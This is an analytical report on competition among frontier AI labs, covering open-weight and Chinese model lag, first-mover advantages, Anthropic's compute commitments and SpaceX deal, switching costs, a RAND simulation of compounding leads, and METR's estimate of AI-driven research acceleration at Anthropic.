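Users' preferences can differ from all of these rankings. In late 2025, GPT-5.2 outscored Claude Opus 4.5 on Cloutier and colleagues' agent tests, but most of the experts they followed credited Opus 4.5 with making agents reliable enough for everyday work. Anthropic had put more effort into the software around its model.

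### Open-weight and Chinese models

Nearly every recent estimate puts the best open-weight models two to seven months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag rose from three months in an earlier analysis to four months for the period since January 2026, but the lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index shrank a great deal.

| Measure | Period | Lag of the best open-weight model | Source |
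|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Earlier average | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | From January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | December 2024 | 9.8 months | *How far behind is open-source AI?* |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Mid-2026 | 2 to 3.5 months | *How far behind is open-source AI?* |
| Length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
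| Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Mantell and Stewart |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3 December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |

Epoch AI's average lead of four months corresponds to an average gap of eight points, but at 14 points a year the frontier would take about seven months to gain eight points. The two durations may differ partly because the frontier advances in jumps. The first closed model to match an open one usually scores well above it, and the long-run trend would have passed the open model's score earlier.

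Cloutier and colleagues describe a repeating cycle in which a frontier lab's advance opens a gap, and open-weight developers then work out how to copy the advance. They estimate that an open-weight model needed 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model. For agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. They conclude that the time to catch up halves with each cycle.

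The halving is much less certain than the cycle itself because it is based on only three cycles, each measured with its own set of tests. The measured time also depends on which closed model it is counted from. In Raschka's figures, which use one index throughout, the lag rises and falls: Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, Kimi K3 was 95, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64.

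Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so these figures are also a useful guide to the gap between China and the United States. The two gaps differ because Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed and American open-weight models are further behind than Chinese ones. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind the frontier at its release on 1 December 2026.

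News reports usually give the gap between Chinese and US AI as a percentage. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites an estimate of 6% for June by the research group Bloomberg Intelligence, down from 9% in May and an average of 10–15% over the previous twelve months. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3%. China Daily is a state newspaper with an interest in good news about Chinese technology, though its figure continues the earlier trend. Percentages also don't measure how long the follower will need to catch up. Scores bunch together near the top of a benchmark, so the percentage can fall while the lag in months stays the same.

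Epoch AI's dates and scores are enough to calculate the lag in days. Each model in the next table was the best Chinese model on the index when it came out.

| Chinese model | Released | First US lab's model to score as high | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated version) | 28 May 2025 | o1 | 162 days |
| Qwen3-235B (updated version) | 25 July 2025 | o3 | 100 days |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | o3 | 204 days |
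| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153 days |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 182 days |

These lags show no clear trend, and the uncertainty in each score is large enough to change any of them by months. In April 2026 Epoch AI also judged the US–China gap to be roughly constant, but thought China's limited access to chips might widen it. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, had suggested that the gap was already growing.

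More recent evidence, however, suggests that the lead has shrunk. According to Mozilla, the best open-weight model was five points behind the frontier on Epoch AI's index on 1 September 2026, compared with an average gap of eight. Two months later, Kimi K3.1 Pro had the shortest lag of any release Raschka lists. Within a week, Fable 5.2 raised the frontier by five points. Chinese labs may have moved somewhat closer during 2026, but they haven't taken the overall lead on any of the general indexes described here.

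### Newcomers and labs that fell behind

xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, shows how quickly a newcomer with enough money can approach the frontier. Its Grok 4 of July 2025 equalled the score that OpenAI's o3 had reached 84 days earlier. Epoch AI's speculative estimates of training compute are 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored about three points higher. If they are right, xAI used more than seven times as much compute for a weaker model.

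xAI didn't keep that position. In April 2026 Grok 4.3 Beta scored 148.9, still below GPT-5, which was by then more than eight months old. The lag had about tripled in nine months. Spending on one very large run evidently wasn't enough to keep xAI close to the leaders.

Meta fell behind the frontier for about a year and then partly recovered. Llama 3.1 405B had brought it close to the frontier in 2024, but Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, scored below o1-mini, which was almost seven months old. Meta then hired heavily and retreated from its policy of releasing its best models openly. A year later Muse Spark, a closed model, was two to four months behind the leaders, depending on the version of the index.

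Google's position also changed quickly in 2026. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 157 in early September, about the level OpenAI had reached six months before. On 13 October Google released Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 166 and matched Fable 5.1, then 42 days old. Part of that 9-point gain comes from comparing Argon with a Flash model, which belongs to Google's cheaper line. Still, SemiAnalysis had predicted Gemini's demise earlier in the year, and Kan and colleagues now admit that this was wrong, but they consider Google well behind OpenAI and Anthropic on difficult professional work.

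Anthropic had a milder setback in the third quarter of 2026, when its revenue growth slowed. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with rivals' in practice. Users had disliked Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and Astra was impressive. A seasonal drop in use may also have contributed. Opus 5.5 drew level with Astra in October, and Fable 5.2 passed it in November, which put Anthropic back in front on Epoch AI's index less than six weeks after the quarter ended.

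### Changes in order and changes in the group

The order among the top labs has changed often, but the group has changed very little. Every leader in the table of Epoch AI's index came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. xAI and Meta each came close without taking first place, and so far Chinese labs have mostly matched models that were months old. Interconnects AI, a newsletter about open models, counts only four substantial providers of closed models, compared with many open-weight developers. Mozilla reports that on 1 September 2026 the top four models on the Artificial Analysis index were closed and the next four were open.

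A reset would explain the changes in ranking, but it would also give outsiders with enough money a fair chance to take the lead. xAI's rapid rise fits that prediction, although its failure to take the lead counts against it. One case can't settle the question, because another newcomer might have spent the same money better.

OpenAI's long run at the top is also hard to interpret. Most of its successive top models were updates within a generation, so they don't test whether a lead survives the move to a new base model. OpenAI has probably trained only four to six new bases since May 2024. Suppose the leading lab has had to defend its place with a new generation five times, each time against two equally strong rivals. If its earlier lead gave it no advantage, it would have a one-in-three chance of winning each round. It would win at least three of the five about 21% of the time by luck, so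 even that result would be weak evidence that leads carry over. It would win at least four less than 5% of the time.

OpenAI also spent more on compute than Anthropic for most of this period, which could explain its wins without any carry-over. The two labs' budgets have only recently become similar, and the lead has changed hands more often since then.

The evidence is clearer against the strongest claim for lasting leads, that being ahead reliably puts a lab further ahead. GPT-4 led for almost a year, but OpenAI's later leads over its nearest rival lasted about seven months at most. In its pitch deck, Anthropic forecast that the decisive advantage would come later, to the labs that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026. The cycles after 2026 have yet to test that forecast fully, but followers have so far matched most of the leading models of 2025 within months.

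## What a leading lab keeps between generations

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have taken turns having the best model, while other labs came close and fell back. None of the three stays ahead for long, but they may be keeping something valuable from one generation to the next. Management researchers have studied a similar question since the 1980s, mostly about firms that enter a new market first.

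*First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) lists three sources of advantage for the first firm in a market. The firm may lead in technology, through greater experience or by winning a research race. It may acquire scarce assets before its rivals do. Its customers may also face switching costs, the expense and trouble of changing supplier. In 1998, Lieberman and Montgomery added network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it (recounted in their 2012 review, *First-mover/pioneer strategies*).

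They also listed the advantages of moving late. A follower can benefit from the pioneer's research without paying for it, and can wait until it is clear which technology works and what customers want. A new technology may give the follower a way into the market, and an established leader may be slow to adapt. AI followers already get the first two advantages when they copy methods or use distillation, and each new base model gives them another chance to get ahead.

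Lieberman and Montgomery count a new generation of a product as a kind of new market, and some pioneers have kept their lead into the next generation while others have lost it. Samsung was first with several generations of memory chips in a row. It earned high profits at the start of each generation, when it had most of the market and little price competition, and spent them on the next. It had first needed a lot of outside money to build the necessary skills. European pioneers of second-generation mobile networks lost their advantages in both market share and profit when the third generation arrived, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip*.

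Lieberman now thinks that first movers do badly on balance, and that many studies missed this because they left out pioneers that had failed. Other researchers found that pioneers do best when technology and markets change slowly, but in AI both change quickly. A leading lab therefore can't assume that its position will last, and each possible advantage has to be examined separately.

### Know-how and how it leaks

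*Old Moats for New Models* (Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, 2025) argues that patents do little to protect frontier models. Google researchers published the transformer design in 2017, much of machine learning may be too abstract to patent, and the field moves faster than patent offices. Labs instead keep their weights, training data and methods secret.

A release immediately shows rivals that a new capability is possible. Failed experiments are easier to hide, because a finished model's answers don't show what its developers tried and abandoned. A rival can still learn about them by hiring someone who worked at the lab. Confidentiality agreements may stop that person from bringing documents, but can't easily stop them from advising against an idea they have seen fail. Most R&D compute goes into work other than final training runs, so such advice could save a follower a lot of money.

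Training a model also takes skills that are hard to write down, such as choosing settings or noticing problems in the data. Azoulay and colleagues compare this with the early years of genetic engineering, when the science was public but newcomers had to learn the craft by working alongside the pioneers. In AI, too, this kind of knowledge probably spreads mainly when experienced people change jobs.

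A leading lab's employees can move to a competitor fairly easily. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, voids almost all agreements that forbid this. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Meta's recovery after its heavy hiring in 2025 suggests that recruitment can bring a lab much closer to the frontier within a year. But Meta didn't take the lead, and its large budget for compute makes the effect of the new staff hard to isolate.

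Leaks are also common in older industries. Lieberman and Montgomery cite 1980s research by Edwin Mansfield, who found that detailed information about new products and processes usually reached rivals within about a year. Imitators could duplicate a patented innovation for about 65% of the pioneer's cost.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that research assets lose 0.5 to 0.7 log points of value a year, which gives a rough idea of how much know-how survives a change of generation. OpenAI's probable new base models came four to fourteen months apart. At the estimated rates, 79–85% of the value would survive a four-month generation and 44–56% would survive a fourteen-month one. The rates themselves come from how quickly leads close, so the calculation isn't independent evidence that know-how makes a lead last.

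### Chips, power and data centres

Lieberman writes in his encyclopedia entry *First mover advantage* (2010) that acquiring scarce resources before competitors "seldom confers a large advantage in practice". Anthropic had nevertheless made $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments by November 2026, nearly all for computing capacity and the infrastructure that supports it. The table shows some of the largest commitments.

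| Supplier or programme | Commitment | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | Anthropic owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | Same |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Same |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Either side can give 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Anthropic Direct, the company's own data-centre programme | $125.2 billion in rent | Five-year leases, with partners running the sites |

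Sean (2026) gives the figures for the three cloud companies in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* and adds that Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver the capacity. Forlini reports the rent for Anthropic Direct. Some commitments last much longer than five years. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors) describes a twenty-year lease on a 401-megawatt site in Kentucky, which the owner will start delivering in late 2027.

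Anthropic's payments rise steeply. Of the $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030, EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. That leaves about $381 billion for the other 39 months, or $117 billion a year. Nearly all the payments after 2030 fall due between 2031 and 2045, so Anthropic will still be paying for today's decisions many model generations from now.

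Reserving capacity early can save money, since short-term capacity cost Anthropic much more in the third quarter of 2026. But a lab with money, or with suppliers and lenders who trust it to pay, can sign a long contract without having the best model. These assets therefore favour the richest lab over the leading one, except where a lab became rich by leading.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with computing power, invest in it and buy its models, but they also compete with it. Forlini quotes Anthropic's warning that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" in a shortage. Google, for example, could then keep chips for its Gemini models even if Anthropic had the better model and more demand for it.

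### SpaceX rents its computers to Anthropic

In February 2026, xAI merged with Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. The combined company owns Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre by Epoch AI's estimate, yet its Grok models had fallen well behind the frontier by that spring.

Anthropic, by contrast, had popular models and too few chips. It discouraged use at busy times by making anything subscribers did between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time use up more of their allowance (Alderson, 2026, *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*).

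In May, Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's older Colossus 1 data centre, which has over 220,000 Nvidia chips. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, use the two companies' filings to trace how the deal then grew. By June it covered about 325,000 chips for $1.25 billion a month, or roughly $5.30 per chip-hour. That is well above the $1.50 to $3.00 that Denain and Wu used in their estimates, although some of the chips may be newer and faster. By October the companies had agreed that Anthropic would pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December.

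SpaceX's accounts show that an unnamed "Customer B" paid it about $5.03 billion in the third quarter, and Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic. Anthropic spent almost the same amount, $5 billion, on short-term capacity that quarter. Most of that capacity may therefore have come from SpaceX, though neither company links the two figures in its filing.

SpaceX had technical reasons for renting out Colossus 1. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into communication delays and mismatched chips when it tried to link the site to its other data centres. Such problems matter most in a large training run, which needs many chips to work in step. The work of serving customers is easier to divide between sites, and Anthropic already had software for assigning work to different kinds of chip. The hardware could therefore be worth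 more to Anthropic than to SpaceX.

Renting out compute may also be more profitable for SpaceX than competing. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that Musk raised this possibility in November and gave lower priority to some of the company's own projects, including Grok Imagine, its image and video generator.

Owning computers is evidently not the same as leading in AI. The compute also went to Anthropic, the lab with more customers, which suggests that a commercial lead can help a lab get the hardware for its next model. But Anthropic's access to this capacity is not secure. From early 2027, SpaceX can give notice and take the chips back for Grok. Musk said that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had wanted a short agreement.

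### If the next model disappoints

Anthropic's long commitments could change from an advantage to a serious danger if its next model sold badly. Its October 2026 sales were equivalent to $81 billion a year, and the $70.7 billion due over the next twelve months equals 87% of that. Kahn notes that many customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice.

If revenue fell by a quarter, to about $61 billion, and stayed there, the commitments alone would exceed it by about $10 billion in the first year and $56 billion a year from then on. By the end of 2030 the gap would total about $193 billion. Anthropic had $131 billion at the time of its filing and raised another $81 billion in its stock-market listing, so it could cover the gap, but it would have only about $19 billion left for salaries and every other expense over more than four years.

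The calculation is crude, because Anthropic could raise prices, find new investors or renegotiate. It could also leave the SpaceX agreements, which would cut its bill by up to $37 billion a year. Still, the calculation suggests that one disappointing model wouldn't bankrupt the company, provided the next one brought customers back, though several weak years in a row might.

Much would depend on why sales had fallen. If customers had gone to a rival with a better model, that rival would need more compute, and Anthropic could try to rent out its spare capacity if its contracts allowed it. SpaceX has rented out spare capacity in this way, and it told the US financial regulator that if Anthropic left, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because compute was in short supply. If demand for AI fell everywhere, however, many companies would have spare capacity at once and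 few would want to rent it. A general slump is more dangerous to a lab with large commitments than one generation in which a competitor has the better model. Google could survive a slump more easily because it has income from other businesses.

Fixed assets can also make a leader slow to change, one form of what Lieberman and Montgomery call incumbent inertia. A lab that has paid for years of one kind of chip may hesitate to adopt a model design that runs better on another. Anthropic has reduced this risk by using chips from Google, Amazon, Nvidia and AMD.

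### Why customers stay or leave

Few of Anthropic's customers have long contracts. Kahn reports that about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. In June, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of services that Anthropic had yet to deliver, which was less than its second-quarter revenue. The company has been offering discounts to businesses that agree to spend a minimum amount over several years. Such contracts would keep revenue coming in during the next generation of models, but at a lower margin.

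Even without contracts, customers don't all switch to the newest model right away. The developers who switched quickly on OpenRouter can change models unusually easily, and Anthropic's sales in autumn 2026 suggest that other customers move more slowly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led or tied for first on Epoch AI's index throughout October, but Anthropic's sales that month were about 19% above their third-quarter average. These figures don't show how many customers a lab keeps when it falls behind in its main business, because demand for AI was growing fast and Anthropic was still ahead in software engineering in September.

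Several things can make a business reluctant to switch, and Lieberman and Montgomery's general list of switching costs fits AI well:

- **Integration:** A company may have connected a model to its own software and written instructions that suit that model. It has to test all of this again with another one.
- **Approval:** Legal and security staff have to vet any supplier that will handle confidential data.
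- **Habit:** Employees learn what a particular model does well and where it makes mistakes.
- **Contracts:** A discount may depend on how much the customer spends.

Most of these ties are to the supplier, so they can outlast any one model. But customers also have to test a lab's new model, which gives them a reason to compare it with rivals' models. Lieberman and Montgomery cite research finding that strong network effects helped pioneers survive when their new products worked with their old ones but not with competitors' products. This suggests a lab could limit the risk of losing customers if their instructions and tools worked with its next model and nobody else's. OpenRouter makes this difficult by giving customers access to many models through the same interface. Cloud companies that sell several labs' models also make switching easier, because a business that has already approved the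 cloud company can try another lab's model with less paperwork.

Consumers have fewer technical reasons to stay, but habit seems to matter a great deal. Although ChatGPT has lost market share, it has kept far more users than its competitors while the top-ranked model for capability has changed many times. Early products often hold people's attention in this way. Lieberman and Montgomery cite a study of discount grocers in Trondheim, Norway, where the pioneer kept an advantage even though the chains' stores were much alike. In money market funds, which are also easy to imitate, the first firm to offer a new type averaged a 29.2% market share, compared with 19.2% for the second and 5.7% for the third.

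But a large market share doesn't guarantee large profits. In a study of many industries, pioneers were more profitable than followers for about 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that, apparently because the pioneers had higher costs. OpenAI has more users than any other lab and much larger losses than Anthropic. It keeps those users between generations, but so far the revenue from them hasn't covered the cost of its next model.

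### Complementary assets and market concentration

An innovation usually needs other assets to make it profitable, such as factories, distribution or a trusted brand. In 1986 the economist David Teece called these "complementary assets". Azoulay and colleagues apply his idea to AI and argue that secrecy and patents won't keep competitors out for long, but control of complementary assets will. They expect a few large companies to dominate frontier models, with newcomers mostly confined to building applications on top of them.

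They name six such assets. For each one, the table adds how useful it would probably be after the lab changes its base model and how a competitor might obtain it.

| Asset | Use in the next generation | How a competitor could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware and the software to run it | High, though larger runs need more | Buy or rent the hardware and develop the software |
| Systems for serving customers | High | Develop them or use a cloud company's |
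| Safety and governance procedures | High, with new tests for new abilities | Develop them or hire people who have |
| Benchmarks and other measures | Falls as models reach the top scores | Use public ones and develop private ones |
| Non-public training data | High while licences last | License similar data, unless the owner has sold exclusive rights |
| Data from users | Depends on how much models can learn from it | Attract users |

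A competitor with enough money and time could obtain most of these. User data is the exception, because a lab needs popular products to collect it.

Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek also saw a tendency towards concentration in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, but their argument starts from economies of scale. Suppose two labs each spend $10 billion developing a generation of models. If one has sales of $40 billion and the other $10 billion, development takes a quarter of the first lab's revenue and all of the second's. The larger lab can cut its prices or spend more on its next model, but only for as long as it keeps those sales.

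OpenAI and Anthropic reached the frontier largely on other companies' computers, which is evidence against the claim that established companies can keep newcomers out by controlling complementary assets such as computers. But both labs needed the owners' cooperation, and an owner such as Google can benefit even when another lab leads. Controlling complementary assets may therefore be a better way to profit from AI than having the best model.

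Azoulay and colleagues thought a large company, most likely Meta, might prevent concentration by releasing its models openly. Meta has since moved away from open releases, and Chinese labs now release most of the strongest open-weight models. Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path* cites estimates by Mozilla, which supports open-source AI, that open models account for about a third of the world's AI work but only about 4% of the revenue. Some of that gap reflects their lower prices, but open models have so far done more to spread the use of AI than its revenue.

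Neither theory of concentration predicts which of the large labs will lead. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have experienced staff, many customers and access to huge amounts of compute, so these assets don't protect any of the three much from the other two. But they do help a lab recover from a bad generation of models. When Anthropic and Google fell behind in 2026, each still had the people, computers and income to produce a much better model within months.

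## Whether a lead can feed its own growth

Staff, customers and computing help a leading lab recover from a weak generation, but a lead would last longer if it also helped produce the next lead. Having more customers might give a lab more data to train its model on, or a better model might speed up the lab's research. If either effect were strong enough, carry-over would rise above one and each lead would be longer than the last.

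### Learning from customers

A lab with a popular product sees what its models do badly. Users rephrase a question that the model misread, reject its code or give up halfway through a task. Staff can turn these failures into practice tasks for the next round of post-training.

So far, labs with more users haven't reliably had better models. In June 2026 ChatGPT had more than four times as many users as Claude, yet the best OpenAI and Anthropic models were almost level on Epoch AI's index. Google had nearly three times as many users as Anthropic but trailed both labs on the index. The labs also differ in budgets and methods, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of user data, but a very strong effect should have been visible.

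One likely reason is that a lab doesn't need a billion users to find common problems. Suppose each user has one conversation a day and a certain mistake occurs once in a million conversations. ChatGPT's 1.1 billion users would produce 1,100 examples a day. Claude's 245 million would produce 245, which is plenty. The lab with more users has a real advantage only with problems so rare that the other lab hardly sees them.

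The kind of use may matter more than the amount. Code either runs or fails, so a lab can tell from programmers' sessions whether its model was right, which it often can't tell from a casual chat. This could help explain Anthropic's strength in software engineering, though good coding models also attract programmers.

Cheap continual learning would make each customer more valuable, because the model would keep the skills it picked up at work. Even then, the lead wouldn't necessarily grow. Suppose a model improves by the same amount each time its total experience doubles, and one lab does four times as much work for customers as its rival. The larger lab's lead then stays at two doublings. It grows only if the better model also wins a larger share of the work. If the larger lab came to do eight times as much work as its rival, for example, it would eventually be three doublings ahead.

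Rivals would probably copy the method, as they copied reasoning models. But they would still have to gain experience from their own customers, or extract some of the leader's through distillation. The leader's advantage therefore depends on how long it has the method to itself and how many customers it wins in that time. If OpenAI and Anthropic adopted the method within weeks of each other, neither would gain much on the other, though both might pull ahead of labs with few customers.

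Switching to a new base model could also lose some of what the old one had learned. The lab would have to use the old model to train the new one, or keep records of the work and train on them again. Customers who want their data kept private would limit how much the lab could store and combine.

### Using a model before anyone else can

A lab can use a new model for its own research before releasing it. GPT-4, for example, became available to the public 218 days after OpenAI finished training it. During such a period, the lab's researchers may have a better assistant than researchers elsewhere. If that helps them finish the next model sooner, the lab will have another head start.

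The leader gains only if its research speeds up more than its rivals' does. If the leader and a rival both work twice as fast, the rival closes the same gap in capability in half the time.

### RAND's simulation of compounding leads

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research institute RAND, works out when such effects make a lead grow. The study simulates two economies, not two labs, and assumes that AI can do any work a person can. It follows three gaps between a leader and a follower: in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it, and in their hardware. Leaving aside the leader's temporary head start, the gaps change each year as follows:

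- change in quality gap = λ₁ × quality gap + β × use gap
- change in use gap = λ₂ × use gap + ρ × quality gap − hardware penalty
- change in hardware gap = λ₃ × hardware gap + μ × income gap

Each gap is a difference between logarithms, so 0 means equality and 0.69 means the leader has twice as much. The hardware penalty applies only when the use gap is larger than the hardware gap, because AI needs chips to run. In that case, the leader also learns only from the use its hardware can support.

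| Symbol | Meaning | Range tested |
|---|---|---|
| λ₁ | How fast the quality gap closes (negative) or feeds itself (positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λ₂ | How fast the use gap closes | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λ₃ | How fast the hardware gap closes | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much wider use improves quality | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better quality widens use | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much extra income adds to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
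| τ | Strength of the hardware penalty | 0.1 to 0.9 |

A lead can compound in three ways. First, if λ₁ is high enough, better AI speeds up AI progress, so the quality gap widens on its own. Second, if λ₁ is negative, wider use and better quality can still reinforce each other faster than both gaps close, which happens when β × ρ > λ₁ × λ₂. Third, when hardware is scarce, the leader can spend its extra income on chips, use more AI and learn more from it. This compounds when β × μ > λ₁ × (λ₃ + μ).

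In one of Sytsma's examples, whether the lead grows depends on the supply of chips. All three λs are −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. With plenty of chips, β × ρ is 0.08, well above the 0.0225 needed, so the lead grows. With too few, β × μ is 0.010, below the 0.015 needed, so the lead shrinks.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn evenly from these ranges. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment responded to it either quickly or slowly. Averaged over all these settings, the results were:

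| Type of outcome | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Leads shrink over time | 21% |
| Leads grow, but the leader's income stays below 100 times the follower's for 20 years | 28% |
| Leads grow, and the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's within 20 years | 51% |

A longer head start made the extreme outcome more common. With fast investment, it occurred in 46% of simulations with a three-month head start and 62% with a two-year head start. But the share in which leads shrank stayed between 20% and 24%. Whether a lead compounds therefore depends on the strength of the feedback, and the size of the initial lead mainly affects how much it grows.

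The 51% depends heavily on the range Sytsma chose for λ₁, so it isn't the probability that one economy will dominate. Sytsma drew λ₁ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which means about five eighths of the simulations assumed that better AI speeds up its own progress. Those simulations produced 1,942 of the 2,024 extreme outcomes. Nearly 80% of them ended in an extreme outcome, compared with about 5% of the others. Sytsma also says that β and ρ, which describe learning from use, have no empirical precedent. The study is more useful for showing which feedback matters than for showing how likely that feedback is.

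Its ranges may not suit labs either. Ignoring the other loops, a λ₁ between −0.30 and 0.50 means a yearly carry-over of 0.74 to 1.65. In Zhang and colleagues' data, only about two fifths of the lift from a new release remained after a year. Ideas and staff also move between labs more easily than between rival economies, and a leading lab has several strong competitors instead of one.

### Why a follower should act early

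Sytsma also tested how well a follower could respond. The most effective package of measures slowed the leader's research and limited its hardware, as strict export controls might. The follower introduced it once the leader's income was five times its own. Among cases that would otherwise have reached a 100-fold gap within 20 years, the strongest version of the package prevented that gap in 93% when AI progress didn't feed itself. When progress did feed itself, the package prevented the gap in only 12% of cases, or about 25% if the follower acted earlier.

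Acting early takes less effort because a compounding gap grows in proportion to its size. If the gap is measured as the natural logarithm of the ratio between leader and follower, it might grow each year by 0.5 times its current size. When the leader is twice as far along, the follower must then make up 0.35 a year just to stop the gap from widening. When the leader is ten times as far along, the follower must make up 1.15 a year. The follower also has less time, since the lead takes 3.8 years to reach 100-fold from twofold, but only 1.4 years from tenfold. A lab can't impose export controls on a rival, but the same arithmetic applies if it tries to catch up by spending more on research.

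The simulated leads took much longer to become extreme than AI labs take to replace their models. According to Sytsma's shorter account, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time to a 100-fold gap was about 10 years when AI progress fed itself and 14.5 years when it didn't.

### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

The best public evidence on whether AI is already speeding up its own progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises it. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times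 as fast wouldn't have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. It said it did this to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believes rivals could copy some of what makes its research faster.

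The measured speed-up also depends on which models are compared. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, its models' scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. Earlier in 2026, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the strength of Claude Mythos may have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't sustain.

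Anthropic's statements became bolder over the year. In its documentation for Mythos, it put the overall speed-up of its research "well short of" twofold. In August it said the figure was still below two, but in a private version of the same report it called it plausible that the speed-up was already greater, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). By early November it had warned in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. That threshold is met when the pace doubles from its earlier level and AI could plausibly explain the doubling. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

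*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a forecast by the AI Futures Project, concludes from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the forecaster who expected the fastest progress had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The forecasters then estimated when a lab would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human team without AI.

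| Forecasting method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much faster staff say they work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growth in the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Keep only the simulations in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

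The last date moves later if the simulations must also show a 1.2-fold speed-up in May. All the authors expect this point to come in 2027 unless labs deliberately slow down. The methods agree fairly well but aren't independent, because they rely heavily on METR's estimate and on Anthropic's reports about itself.

Sytsma's formula gives a rough estimate of how much a 1.7-fold speed-up would help a leader. It starts from software progress of 1.4 log points a year, and assumes that half of this progress improves AI quality and that the leader keeps a quarter of any speed-up. A fourfold speed-up then gives a λ₁ of about 0.5, the top of the range in the simulations. A 1.7-fold speed-up gives a λ₁ of 0.12, which means a carry-over of 1.13 a year. The carry-over is above one only if rivals have no similar speed-up.

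### Why progress speeds up less than researchers do

Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models make them about 12 times as productive, yet the company's overall progress has only doubled. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how both could be true:

1. Better methods are only one source of progress, and growing training compute is another. If compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve two to three times as fast to double total progress.
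2. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as researchers' work. If the two matter equally, four times as much work only doubles the rate of discovery. A two- to threefold rate therefore takes four to nine times as much work.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps tenfold.

It is very uncertain how much speeding up researchers would speed up overall progress. In an analysis METR (2026) published in July, Thomas Kwa guessed that making researchers about 3.5 times as fast would be enough to double the pace of overall progress.

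If experiments are the bottleneck, a rival can make up for a weaker model with more chips. Under Cotra's assumption that work and experiments matter equally, doubling either researchers' speed or the compute for experiments makes discovery about 1.4 times as fast. A rival with twice as many chips could therefore keep pace with a leader whose model made its researchers twice as fast.

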